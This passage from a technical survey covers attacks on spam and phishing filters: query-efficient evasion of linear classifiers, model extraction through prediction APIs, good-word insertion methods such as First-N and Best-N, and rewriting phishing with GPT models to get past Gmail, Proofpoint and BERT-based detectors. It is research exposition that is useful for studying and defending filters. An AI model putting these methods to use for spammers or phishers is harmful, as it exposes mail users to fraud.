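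With 1,000 features there are 2,000 directions, so seven rounds take at most 2,000 × 7 = 14,000 queries. The count reaches this limit only if the filter keeps blocking every direction.

This happens when the blocked region is round, because the attacker then has no directions to drop. In that case, the attacker would do better to finish the binary search in one direction and then check the others once. But if the region is much longer in some directions than in others, the attacker could waste many queries on a direction that a single check would have eliminated. Nelson and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches in a K-step variant, in which the attacker takes K binary search steps in one direction, then tests the remaining directions at the new lower bound. If the filter blocks all the test messages, the attacker has made K steps of progress with only one round of checks. If it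 delivers any of them, the attacker can drop at least one direction.

With K set to √L, rounded up, the variant needs at most L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D queries. Leaving out constant factors, this is O(L + √L·D), compared with O(L·D) for the simple search. The limits for 1,000 features and a starting ratio of 1,024 are:

| ε | L | Simple search | K-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 14,000 | 14,007 |
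| 0.01 | 10 | 20,000 | 18,010 |
| 0.001 | 13 | 26,000 | 18,013 |
| 0.0001 | 17 | 34,000 | 22,017 |

The K-step variant has no advantage at an accuracy of 10%, which is probably close enough for most spammers. Extra accuracy adds relatively few queries with either method, since making ε a thousand times smaller less than triples the query limit. Extra features add more, because doubling D roughly doubles the number of queries.

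Nelson and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method needs at least max(D, L) queries, which is 1,000 here. Suppose the filter has blocked fewer than 1,000 test points and delivered none with a cost below the upper bound. The blocked points and the preferred point all lie in a flat slice of the 1,000-dimensional space, just as any three points in a room lie in one plane. The attacker doesn't know how far the blocked region extends at right angles to the slice. The filter might block everything below the upper bound, or its blocked region might be so thin that a point just above the lower bound gets through. Both possibilities fit the filter's answers, and no single point has close to the lowest cost in both cases.

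The regions in this proof don't have the flat boundary of a linear classifier, so the minimum of 1,000 applies to an attacker who knows only that the blocked region is convex. An attacker who knows more can sometimes need far fewer queries. Suppose the attacker knows that a linear filter gives a positive weight to one of 1,000 features and zero to the rest. They can lower 500 features by a large amount and see whether the point gets through, which halves the number of candidates. Ten such queries are enough to find the feature.

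For linear filters in general, Nelson and colleagues propose searching only half of the directions, which would reduce the limit in the example to 7,000. They move each feature toward its value in the delivered sample, which can exclude the best direction. In the two-feature example, the point (4, −8) scores 8, so the filter delivers it. An attacker who starts with that sample would raise the first feature and lower the second, and the lowest cost they could find would be 4. Lowering the first feature instead costs only 2.

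The attacker can also do without some of the starting information. Without a delivered sample, they can test every direction at 2, 4, 16 and then 256 times the lower bound, and so on, until something gets through. Without a lower bound, they can find one with a similar search in the other direction. They can leave features they can't change out of the search. Features with zero cost are harder to deal with, because a zero-cost solution could lie any distance away and no finite search can rule it out.

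All these counts assume continuous features. With yes-or-no features, the argument about corners fails. An attacker can get "refinance offer" past the seven-word filter at a cost of 2 by adding two different words, but not by adding "meeting" twice. Multi-line search therefore suits network measurements better than lists of words.

### Measuring cost by distance

A linear cost function is a natural choice for a spammer because each changed word adds to the total. An attacker could instead use straight-line distance, known as L2 cost. The points with cost at most C then form a ball, which has no corners.

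Testing the two directions for each feature now proves much less. With two features, the filter might block all four points at distance 1 but deliver a point just beyond the straight line between two of them, at a distance of about 0.71. With D features, the distance within which every point is guaranteed to be blocked shrinks to 1/√D. For 1,000 features, the nearest deliverable point found could be almost 32 times as far away as the nearest one that exists.

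The attacker can test more directions, but the number needed grows very quickly. To get within 10% of the minimum, every possible direction must lie within about 25 degrees of a tested one. Eight evenly spaced tests are enough in a plane. In a space with many dimensions, each test covers only a tiny share of the directions. Nelson and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs at least

α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1+ε)² / ((1+ε)² − 1)

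in the worst case. For ε = 0.1, α is about 5.76, which gives a minimum of about 1,100 queries for 10 features and 7 million for 20. For 1,000 features the minimum has 380 digits.

A linear filter is still vulnerable to attackers who care about straight-line (L2) distance. The bound applies to an attacker who must allow for every convex blocked region. An attacker who knows that the filter is linear can estimate the weights with Lowd and Meek's line searches and then move at right angles to the boundary, which is the shortest way across it. Attackers can also handle L2 cost whenever the delivered region is convex, as it is for a linear filter, but the general method for that case needs many more queries than multi-line search.

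### Combinations of linear classifiers

A defender might run several linear filters and block a message only when all of them flag it. The blocked region is then the overlap of the filters' blocked regions. An overlap of convex regions is convex, so multi-line search still works for continuous features and L1 costs. Extra filters don't raise the limit of 2·D·L queries.

If the system blocks a message whenever any filter flags it, the delivered region is the convex one. The attacker may then be unable to get a message through by changing only one feature. Suppose one filter blocks points whose first feature is above 1, another blocks points whose second feature is above 1, and the attacker prefers (3, 3). If the attacker lowers only one feature, one filter still blocks the point. The smallest change that works, summed over both features, is a total change of 4, which moves the point to (1,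 1).

For this case, Nelson and colleagues use a randomized algorithm by Bertsimas and Vempala. The attacker sets a budget and takes a random walk through the delivered region, using queries to stay inside it. If the walk reaches a point within the budget, the search succeeds. Otherwise, the attacker averages the sampled points and cuts the region through that average, discarding a part that can't contain a solution within the budget. The attacker knows the cost function, so can choose the cut without queries. Each cut is likely to remove at least a third of the remaining volume. If many cuts produce no solution, the budget is probably too low, and the attacker uses binary search to find the right one.

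The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, because the method needs about D cuts, D samples for each cut and D³ steps of the walk for each sample. With D = 1,000 features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries, even before constant and logarithmic factors. The query count is polynomial, so the method is efficient in theory, but it needs far too many queries to run against a mail server.

With yes-or-no features, even two linear filters can be extremely hard to evade with few changes. Suppose three words have weights of +1, +2 and −3 in one filter and −1, −2 and +3 in the other. Both thresholds are 0, and the system blocks a message if either filter does. Only messages whose weights add up to exactly 0 get through, namely the empty message and the message with all three words. With more words, the defender can choose weights so that the system delivers only the empty message and one secret combination.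 For an attacker who already has the empty message, each blocked query rules out only one candidate, out of about a million if there are 20 words. A system this strict would be useless for email, but it shows that Lowd and Meek's guarantee of at most twice the MAC for a single filter doesn't carry over to every pair of filters.

*On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studies filters that combine several linear classifiers. In *Research*, Lowd describes the results as showing that unions and intersections of linear classifiers' regions can also be vulnerable to attacks like those on a single filter. Adding filters therefore doesn't guarantee protection, and how hard the combination is to evade depends on how the filters are combined.

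An attacker who has access to all the classifiers doesn't need to search for their boundaries, but still has to choose a change that works against several of them. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) treat this as a game between the attacker and a defender, and show that the attacker may need to choose at random among several changes. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) design an attack against defenders who randomize among classifiers, with guarantees for binary linear classifiers.

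### Solving for the weights

If the filter reveals exact scores, an attacker doesn't need to search for the boundary. Against the seven-word filter, they can send an empty message and seven one-word messages. The empty message scores 0, "refinance" scores 0.9, "meeting" scores −0.8, and so on. After these eight queries, the attacker has all the weights and can work out the smallest change that evades the filter without another query.

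The attacker can also work out the weights from messages that contain several words. Suppose the attacker already knows that the empty message scores 0. "Refinance offer" scores 1.2, "refinance click" scores 1.2 and "offer click" scores 0.6. Each word appears in two of the messages, so the three weights add up to half of 3.0, which is 1.5. Subtracting the 0.6 for "offer click" leaves 0.9 for "refinance". In general, each score gives one linear equation, and a filter with D features has D+1 unknowns, the D weights and a constant. The attacker can solve for them with D+1 queries if no equation follows from the others.

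Email headers are also less of an obstacle when the attacker can see scores. If the headers add 0.4 to every test message, the empty message scores 0.4 and "meeting" scores −0.4, so the difference is still −0.8. If the mail system rejects empty messages, the attacker can add each word to the same ordinary email and compare the scores.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method for model extraction, which means copying a model through its answers. Their targets were logistic regression models that reported probabilities, which they converted to log odds to get linear equations. They trained the models on several public and synthetic two-class data sets and extracted each one with D+1 queries, 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input, and the probabilities differed by less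 than one part in a billion.

They also attacked models on Amazon's machine learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Extracting a model that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. This model had 650 unknowns, with 64 weights and a constant for each of its ten classes. A model trained on census data took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, extracting any of the two-class models would have cost less than 10 cents.

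The attacker in these experiments could choose all the queries in advance and submit them together, but with labels alone, the next useful query depends on the previous answers. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner trained the filter on. Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters learned from 500,000 messages, but an attacker with exact scores could recover the weights of their 23,000 dictionary words with 23,001 queries.

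Rounding a score loses little information when the message is a single word. Suppose the seven-word filter's scores are log odds and it reports probabilities to the nearest percent. "Meeting" comes back as 31%, which converts to −0.80, and "thanks" comes back as 48%, which converts to −0.08 instead of −0.1. Both estimates are accurate enough to plan an attack because one-word messages score close to 50%, where a small change in the score changes the probability most.

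An obvious defense is to report only labels and hide the scores. Tramèr and colleagues tested it by extending Lowd and Meek's line searches to more kinds of model and by adapting a method from active learning. For a variety of model types, the copies still agreed with the targets on more than 99% of the input space. The attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations, with the largest increases for multiclass regression models and neural networks.

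For yes-or-no features, hiding the scores can make a much larger difference. With 20 words, Chistikov and Voronenko's lower bound is 184,756 labels, whereas 21 exact scores are enough. The difference is much smaller for an attacker who only wants to evade a linear filter with 1,000 continuous features. Exact scores reveal every weight in 1,001 queries, and multi-line search needs at most 14,000 labels to get within 10% of the MAC.

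### What one answer can reveal

A label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. Ten labels can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible filters, however cleverly the attacker chooses the queries. If the attacker knows that each of the seven words has a weight between −1 and +1 in steps of 0.1, each word has 21 possible weights and there are about 1.8 billion possible filters. Telling them all apart would take at least 31 labels.

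No number of labels would be enough, because many of these filters make identical decisions, including any that differ only in scale. Testing all 128 possible messages reveals everything that labels can. An attacker who only wants to evade the filter doesn't need to tell these filters apart, since filters that make the same decisions also have the same MAC.

Most labels carry much less than one bit. If a test message has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, its label carries about a hundredth of a bit on average, because the attacker can almost always guess the answer. Binary search gets close to a full bit from each query by testing points where both answers are about equally likely. Randomly padding blatant spam reveals little per query because the filter will almost certainly block the message.

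A score can carry more information because it has more possible values. Scores from the seven-word filter range from −1.6 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, so there are 32 possible values and each score can carry up to five bits. The score of a one-word message is enough to determine which of the 21 possible weights that word has.

The rule of one query per weight applies when the weights can be any real numbers. An attacker who knows that they are all multiples of 0.1 can sometimes use fewer queries. Suppose the filter counts every occurrence of a word, and the attacker sends a message with "thursday" a hundred times and "meeting" once. The score is 100 × (−0.5) − 0.8 = −50.8. If both weights lie between −1 and +1, only −0.5 for "thursday" and −0.8 for "meeting" give this score, so one query reveals both weights.

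Some systems give answers that fall between a yes-or-no label and a score, such as a choice among several categories. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) studied such answers in a different setting, the search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a classifier return a label chosen by an attacker. They constructed two families of 48 possible classifiers with five labels and calculated how many queries guarantee finding a working trigger. One family needs 5 queries and the other needs 15, even though each query returns every label equally often in both. The counts differ because answers in the faster family keep splitting the remaining candidates in half, while an answer in the slower one may rule out only one. If each answer reveals only whether the trigger worked, both families need 47 queries.

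## Laboratory attacks without feedback

A passive attacker has to guess which words are good. Lowd and Meek measured how well such guesses work against their two Hotmail filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy. Other researchers have tried guessed words, and more recently whole rewritten messages, on other filters. The results vary widely between filters.

### The Hotmail test bed

All 500,000 training messages dated from before May 1, 2004. Lowd and Meek held back 10,000 of them to choose the filters' settings, then tested the filters on another 10,000 messages that arrived between May 1 and May 8. The test messages belonged to users whose mail was not in the training set. The filters used about 290,000 features, which were the tokens and header properties that occurred at least ten times in the training mail.

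Good words worked even better when the filters blocked 5% of legitimate mail instead of 10%. A filter needs a higher threshold to block less legitimate mail, so every spam message it still blocks scores closer to the threshold.

Because the median blocked spam has a gap of 1 on the rescaled weights, a list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. Lowd and Meek calculated from the weights how many words each passive method would need, without running padded messages through the filters. This is reasonable for a linear classifier because the weights add up, although an added word has no effect if the spam already contains it. The more blatant half of the blocked spam needs longer lists than the ones below.

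### Three ways to guess

The simplest method is a dictionary attack, which adds random dictionary words. A frequent word attack adds the most common words in ordinary English. Lowd and Meek took the top 1,000 words from Reuters news articles and from the written and spoken parts of the British National Corpus, plus 865 common words from Usenet. A frequency ratio attack also uses a sample of spam, and adds the words that are most common in ordinary English relative to spam. The frequency ratio lists had 1,000 words each, except the Usenet list, which had 250.

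| Method | Source of words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Dictionary | makes spam look worse | makes spam look worse |
| Frequent words | Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| | Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Frequency ratio | Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| | Written English | 133 | 305 |
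| | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| | Usenet | 257 | 149 |

The average dictionary word had a positive weight in both filters. Adding 132 random words would raise a message's naive Bayes score by 1, which would double the gap between the median blocked spam's score and the filter's threshold. Lowd and Meek credit Graham-Cumming with the explanation that most email is spam and many spammers already add random words, so a random word is more likely to look like a sign of spam.

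Frequent words at least moved the score in the attacker's favor, but the attacker would usually need more of them than the list contained. The one exception was the Usenet list against the maximum entropy filter, where the attack needed 845 of the list's 865 words. With that many words added to a short advertisement, most of the message would be padding.

The frequency ratio works better because it in effect ranks words as a naive Bayes filter does, by how their use differs between legitimate mail and spam. Suppose one word appears in 12% of legitimate messages and 10% of spam, and another in 2% of legitimate messages and 0.2% of spam. The naive Bayes formula gives the common word a weight of about −0.2 and the rare one about −2.3. A frequent word attack picks the common word, while a frequency ratio attack picks the rare one.

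The imitation is far from exact. If an attack needs 112 words from a list, those words have an average weight of about −0.009, but the average negative weight in the same filter was −0.024. Even the best list must therefore have contained many weak, neutral or bad words. With test messages, Lowd and Meek could cut the number of words needed to 29 for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy.

### Choosing a list blind

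The four frequency ratio lists rank in exactly opposite order for the two filters. Reuters is the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and Usenet is the reverse. Lowd and Meek report this without explaining it, but it may come from how each filter learns its weights.

Suppose a word occurs in ten legitimate training messages and no spam, and the filter was trained on equal numbers of each. Naive Bayes bases the word's weight on those ten messages alone. If the filter adds 0.1 to each count to avoid probabilities of zero, the word looks 101 times as common in legitimate mail and gets a weight of about −4.6 before rescaling. A word found in 5,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages gets only about −1.6. Lowd and Meek found clusters of naive Bayes weights that came from words seen a few times in only one kind of mail.

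The maximum entropy training penalized large weights, so a word's weight moved far from zero only if that improved the predictions for enough messages. A word found in ten messages would usually keep a weight near zero, while one found in 6,000 could get a much larger weight. The top of the Reuters ranking probably contains many news words that are rare in email, which would make it strong against naive Bayes and weak against maximum entropy. The Usenet list started from 865 very common words, so even its best words appear in a lot of mail. It also kept more than a quarter of those candidates, and this looser selection would weaken it against naive Bayes.

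An attacker who picks the Reuters list because naive Bayes is the most popular filter will need 735 words instead of 149 if the target uses maximum entropy. The spoken English list is the safest choice because it needs at most 256 words against either filter, but the attacker would have to see the results for both filters to know that. Without feedback, the attacker also can't tell whether spam got no response because the list failed to get it past the filter or because nobody wanted what it offered.

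### Random and common words on other filters

Graham-Cumming had found much the same when he tested random words on his own filter, POPFile. When he added them to a short spam message, the filter delivered only 0.04% of the resulting messages.

In a second experiment from 2004, described in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu trained two open-source filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, using a pool of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then padded one short advertisement for anti-spyware software with between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. Some versions used random dictionary words, and others used common English words, excluding any that seemed typical of spam.

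CRM114 caught every version. The common words even raised its median spam score, possibly because they formed sequences that the filter associated with spam. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", gave way as the padding grew:

| Words added | Random words: unsure | Random words: legitimate | Common words: unsure | Common words: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 63 | 0 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 516 | 0 | 984 | 0 |
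| 100 | 978 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 1,000 |

With 50 common words added, SpamBayes was unsure about nearly all the spam messages and accepted none as legitimate, although Graham-Cumming later summarized the result as 50 words being enough to get spam past the filter. Getting the messages accepted took about 100 words. Adding the original advertisement to the training mail helped the filter a little, reducing the number accepted with that many words from 943 to 735.

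Random words worked against SpamBayes, which contradicts the POPFile result. Wittel and Wu thought the training mail or the scoring method might explain the difference. Their test also used only one advertisement, consisting of a sentence and a link, so the added words had few bad tokens to outweigh.

Graham-Cumming reports another objection from critics, that the test messages had minimal headers. Most Bayesian filters rely heavily on header information, which padding the body of a message does not change. The padding therefore had less evidence to outweigh in this test than it would in a real mailbox.

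### Inserting words into mail for neural filters

Many newer filters are neural networks that take account of word order, so they don't assign one fixed weight to each word. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who can query such a model and observe its responses, which makes the attack active.

Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested a passive attack, which chose words to add to spam without using the target filters' answers. They trained a linear support vector machine as a surrogate model and adjusted the features of spam messages until this surrogate classified them as legitimate. They took the words whose features had changed most and kept those that appeared only in legitimate mail. They then inserted these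 words into spam aimed at filters built on two older language models, BERT and GPT-2.

The method produced 11 words for a collection of mail from the energy company Enron. Placing them after the first sentence of a message made the filters miss 27% to 38% of the spam, compared with 1% to 4% without the attack. The words made little difference at the end of a message but got all the spam through at the beginning. Position would not affect a filter that only adds up word weights.

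Tang and Li think that the opening words shape how the model interprets the rest, but the filters' input limit could be a simpler explanation. The filters processed only the first 32 tokens of each message, and these models split unusual words into several tokens. Eleven rare words at the start could fill most of that space and push the spam out of the filter's input, while words at the end of a long message would never reach the filter. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Tang and Li also found that words placed after the first sentence often worked better when written into a sentence of their own, but that sentence was longer than the words alone, so the same doubt applies.

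A small student study from Washington State University found similar but much weaker effects. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a 2026 poster by Liu and Stirewalt, reports that a filter built on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, detected 99.7% of phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Adding harmless words such as "meeting" and "report" lowered detection to 95.9% when the words came at the start of the email and to 99.0% when they came at the end.

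Such an attack can also depend heavily on inside knowledge. The Enron list includes "kaminski", an employee's surname, and "enrononline", the company's trading platform, while the one for a linguistics mailing list includes "phonetic" and "grammar". Graham expected words like these to protect personal filters. Tang and Li could find them because they trained the surrogate on mail from the same collection as the target's. An outsider would have to guess them from public text. Results on the Enron collection or a global Hotmail filter don't establish how well that would work against thousands of mailboxes with separately trained filters.

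### Rewriting the message

An attacker can also lower a message's spam score by removing words the filter associates with spam. *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, 2007) proposed replacing such words with synonyms. Language models have since made it easy to rephrase the whole message.

*Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) compared word swapping with rewriting by GPT-3.5 on SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, in its default configuration. The tests used only spam that the filter had caught in its original form. Swapping words from a list of more than 750 got at most 0.4% of it through. Rewriting by GPT-3.5, which cost about 0.17 cents per email, got 9.4% through when the messages kept their original headers, apart from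 anonymized addresses and a new date, and 73.7% through when they had minimal headers.

The second figure covers only 137 messages. After Josten and Weis stripped the headers, SpamAssassin accepted 91% of the spam before any rewriting, and those messages were dropped from the test. Their headline figure of 95.8% of spam getting through includes them, so it mainly reflects the missing headers. The comparison supports the old criticism of Wittel and Wu's test. Even the 9.4% figure doesn't account for sender reputation, a mail service's record of what an address or server has sent before, because the messages had placeholder addresses and went to a local test server.

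Rewriting also affected commercial filters. *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rephrase 600 phishing emails, first with instructions alone and then with three examples of successful rewriting. The table shows how many emails each filter missed.

| Filter | Original | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
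| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |

Even naive Bayes caught about 70% of the emails in the hardest condition. In a second collection of 400 advance-fee scams, the examples hardly helped the attack. Gmail missed 4 of the original emails, 49 after the simpler rewriting and 51 after the rewriting with examples. The rewritten emails replaced urgent demands and talk of large payments with phrases such as "account update". Graham doubted that anyone could sell a mortgage without naming it, but a phishing email only needs a believable reason to click a link, so it can omit most of its bad words.

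### No single rewrite suits every filter

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison, in *SoK*, testing ten phishing detectors. To isolate the effect of wording, they used the same 1,600 phishing messages rewritten in three ways: by swapping synonyms, by following fixed rules, and by letting a language model rephrase more freely. They scored detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing.

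SecureNet, a neural detector, scored 0.74 on the synonym versions and 0.46 on the freer ones. SpamAssassin scored lower on the synonym versions (0.23) than on the freer ones (0.42). The better kind of rewriting therefore depends on a filter the attacker can't observe, as does the choice between the Reuters and Usenet lists.

The choice of language model also matters. When Chen and colleagues kept the instructions the same and changed only the model, SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while a detector based on decision trees caught 87.8%. Both detectors scored about 0.20 overall on that mail, so the second must have flagged more harmless messages too.

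Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written mail than on human-written mail, but the two sets came from different collections, which Chen and colleagues caution could explain some of the difference. The phishing emails that SecureNet missed after free rewriting contained fewer explicit requests to log in or submit information, which suggests that the detector relied on such phrases much as a linear filter relies on bad words.

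Some newer classifiers are less sensitive to wording. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, generated six new versions of each of 3,300 emails and used two large language models to sort them into phishing, spam and valid mail. Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on the new versions than on the originals, but Gemini-3.1-Pro was equally accurate or up to two percentage points more accurate. The versions varied in length and in the organizations they named, but the researchers hadn't designed them to evade a filter, so the result doesn't show how accurate Gemini would be under a deliberate attack.

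Information outside the text helped the models here too. Given only the subject and body, Qwen classified 1,190 phishing emails as valid and Gemini classified 33. When Toth and colleagues added the sender, links and attachment names, the numbers fell to 882 and 13. They had generated much of this extra information artificially, however, so the improvement may be larger or smaller for real mail.

All of these results depend on when the filter learned its weights. Lowd and Meek gave their passive attacker spam from April 2004, the last month of the filters' training period, so the two were about as close in time as public data allows. The rewriting studies often pair old mail with new attacks. The spam collection that Josten and Weis used was almost 20 years old. Toth and colleagues cite an experiment in which conventional classifiers trained on old collections lost up to 40 percentage points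 of accuracy on phishing written by language models.

The security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia and Chicago found that AI now generates about half of all spam, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. A working filter that trains on current mail has already learned from many such messages, so rewriting may help an attacker less against it than against a filter trained on an old collection.

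## Laboratory attacks with yes-or-no feedback

In his active attack on POPFile, Graham-Cumming sent a single user 10,000 copies of a short spam message, each with random words added. When the web bug showed that a copy had arrived, he trained a second Bayesian filter on its words. The second filter learned which words tended to appear in delivered messages, and from these he obtained a small set that could get spam through.

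The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In the mailing list thread where Graham-Cumming described his search of public text, the programmer Tim Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott there. Peters pointed out that the same words meant nothing special in his own mail, so a spammer would have to repeat this laborious process for each user. Wittel and Wu also thought the attack took too much effort to use on one person, but suggested that it might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter.

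Graham-Cumming's web bug could confirm that a message had got through the filter, but not that one had been blocked, because the user might have received the message and never opened it. An attacker with their own account behind a shared filter avoids this problem by checking where each test message ends up.

### Starting near the threshold

Random padding wastes queries when the filter blocks nearly everything. In Graham-Cumming's test without feedback, 0.04% of the padded messages got through. At that rate, 10,000 messages would produce about four deliveries and about 51 bits of information, an average of 0.005 bits per answer. As few as 51 well-chosen queries could provide the same amount. Even a delivery is hard to interpret, because the message mixes good, bad and neutral words and the answer applies to all of them together.

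The Hotmail filters would have been just as hard to attack this way. Adding random dictionary words raised a message's spam score on average, and even the best word in the naive Bayes filter would close only 13% of the gap between the median blocked spam's score and the blocking threshold.

Lowd and Meek start instead from a witness pair, two messages that differ by one word, of which the filter blocks one and passes the other. The two messages' distances from the threshold add up to the size of that word's weight. No rescaled weight in the naive Bayes filter was larger than 0.133 in size, so both messages are within 0.133 of the threshold, compared with 1 for the median blocked spam. Adding one good word to the blocked message can therefore be enough to get it through, and the attacker knows which word changed the result.

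### First-N: keeping the first good words found

First-N is the simpler of Lowd and Meek's two attacks. The attacker takes the blocked message from the witness pair, adds one dictionary word and queries the filter. If the filter delivers the message, the word must be good, so the attacker puts it on the list. The attacker then removes the word from the message, tries the next one, and stops after finding N good words.

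For the seven-word filter, suppose the witness pair is the empty message and "offer", which the filter blocks with a score of 0.3. Testing the other six words in alphabetical order gives these answers:

| Word added to "offer" | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| attached | 0.1 | blocked |
| click | 0.6 | blocked |
| meeting | −0.5 | delivered |
| refinance | 1.2 | blocked |
| thanks | 0.2 | blocked |
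| thursday | −0.2 | delivered |

First-N finds "meeting" and "thursday" but misses "attached" and "thanks". Those are also good words, but their weights of −0.2 and −0.1 are too small to close a gap of 0.3. Delivery therefore proves that the added word is good, but the word may still be good if the message is blocked.

Missing the weakest words barely hurts the attacker, and a narrower gap can even produce a worse list. Suppose the blocked message is "offer attached", which scores 0.1. An attacker who wants two words and tests candidates in the same order finds "meeting" and then "thanks", and stops before reaching "thursday".

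If the gap is too wide, the attack finds no good words. For example, no single good word can close the gap of 0.9 for the blocked message "refinance", so the attacker uses six queries without learning whether any of the words are good. Lowd and Meek suggest restarting from a different pair or using a larger word list.

In more than 60% of runs against the Hotmail filters, First-N found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries, so more than one test in ten succeeded. An answer with a one in ten chance of being "delivered" carries about half a bit of information, nearly a hundred times as much as an answer at Graham-Cumming's 0.04% delivery rate. Runs averaged 3,083 queries for naive Bayes and 4,262 for maximum entropy, so some must have taken many thousands. The slow runs probably started from a pair of messages with a wide gap in score, which few words could close.

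### Best-N: ranking the good words

In the second attack, Best-N, the attacker looks for the good words with the most negative weights. Labels don't reveal weights directly, so the attacker compares good words by testing them in messages that are harder to get delivered.

The attacker first goes through the whole dictionary twice, adding each word to the blocked message from the witness pair to find good words, as in First-N, and then to the delivered message to find bad ones. In the example, the delivered message is empty, and adding "click" or "refinance" gets it blocked, so both words are bad.

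The attacker then adds one of the bad words to the blocked message and tests each good word on the new message, "offer click", which scores 0.6. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to −0.2 and gets the message delivered, but adding "thursday" lowers it only to 0.1, and the message stays blocked. "Meeting" must therefore have a more negative weight than "thursday".

Lowd and Meek describe the test as comparing the good word with the bad word. Strictly, the good word has to outweigh the bad word plus the original gap, which here is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the attacker compares every good word with the same total.

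A bad word is useful to the attacker only if some good words get the message delivered and others don't. "Offer refinance" scores 1.2, which is too high for either "meeting" or "thursday" to bring below the threshold, so the attacker learns nothing from it. The attacker also learns nothing if every good word gets the message delivered.

The attack uses these divisions to narrow the search. Suppose the attacker has found 1,000 good words and wants the best 100:

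- With the first bad word, 400 of the 1,000 good words get the message delivered. The best 100 must be among them, so the attacker discards the other 600.
- With the second, 70 of the remaining 400 succeed. All 70 belong in the best 100, so the attacker puts them on the list and looks for 30 more among the other 330.
- With the third, 50 of the 330 succeed. That is more than the attacker needs, so they discard the other 280 and look for the last 30 among these 50.

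These three rounds take 1,000 + 400 + 330 = 1,730 queries. The attacker continues until the list is complete, or until ten bad words in a row make no progress. In the second case, they fill the remaining places at random from the good words still under consideration. If every bad word outweighs every good word, no ranking is possible and the attacker picks the whole list at random. Lowd and Meek say that even then the list is no less effective than one from First-N.

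Best-N makes most of its queries before it starts ranking words. It goes through the 23,000-word dictionary twice, which takes 46,000 queries. On average, the whole attack took 61,982 queries against naive Bayes and 68,987 against maximum entropy, so finding the witness pair and ranking the words took about 16,000 and 23,000 queries respectively.

An attacker could save many queries by testing fewer words. Lowd and Meek suggest using a passive method first, then running Best-N only on the words with the best and worst frequency ratios. With 2,000 candidates, the two passes would take 4,000 queries instead of 46,000. The attacker might miss a few of the best words but would skip most of the words whose weights are close to zero.

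### How many words the attacks saved

Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each filter, for list lengths from 100 to 5,000 words. They compared the results with the best passive lists by the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam delivered.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
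| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Every list had more than nine words, so the word counts appear to be calculated from the average weight of the words on a list, as they were for the passive attacks. If nine words are enough, their average weight must be about −0.11. The queries produced a list of at least 100 words, from which a spammer could choose a different nine for each message.

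Lowd and Meek also added words from the lists to actual spam. For each message, they chose words at random from a list of 1,000 and added them one at a time until the filter delivered it. If 100 words weren't enough, they gave up and sent the original message. With First-N lists, the amount of spam blocked fell by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy. With Best-N lists, it fell by 87.2% and 99.9%.

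These results agree with the word counts. If 59 words get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, up to 100 could plausibly get 62.5% through. A real spammer would need more queries to find exactly how many words each message needs, but could avoid those queries by always adding 100.

These figures come from one collection of mail and two filters. Later experiments often skipped the queries. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that other researchers used the most frequent words in legitimate mail in place of words an attacker might find. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) did this in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*. Such experiments can measure how much damage good words do, but not how many queries it takes to find them.

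### Why the more accurate filter was easier to probe

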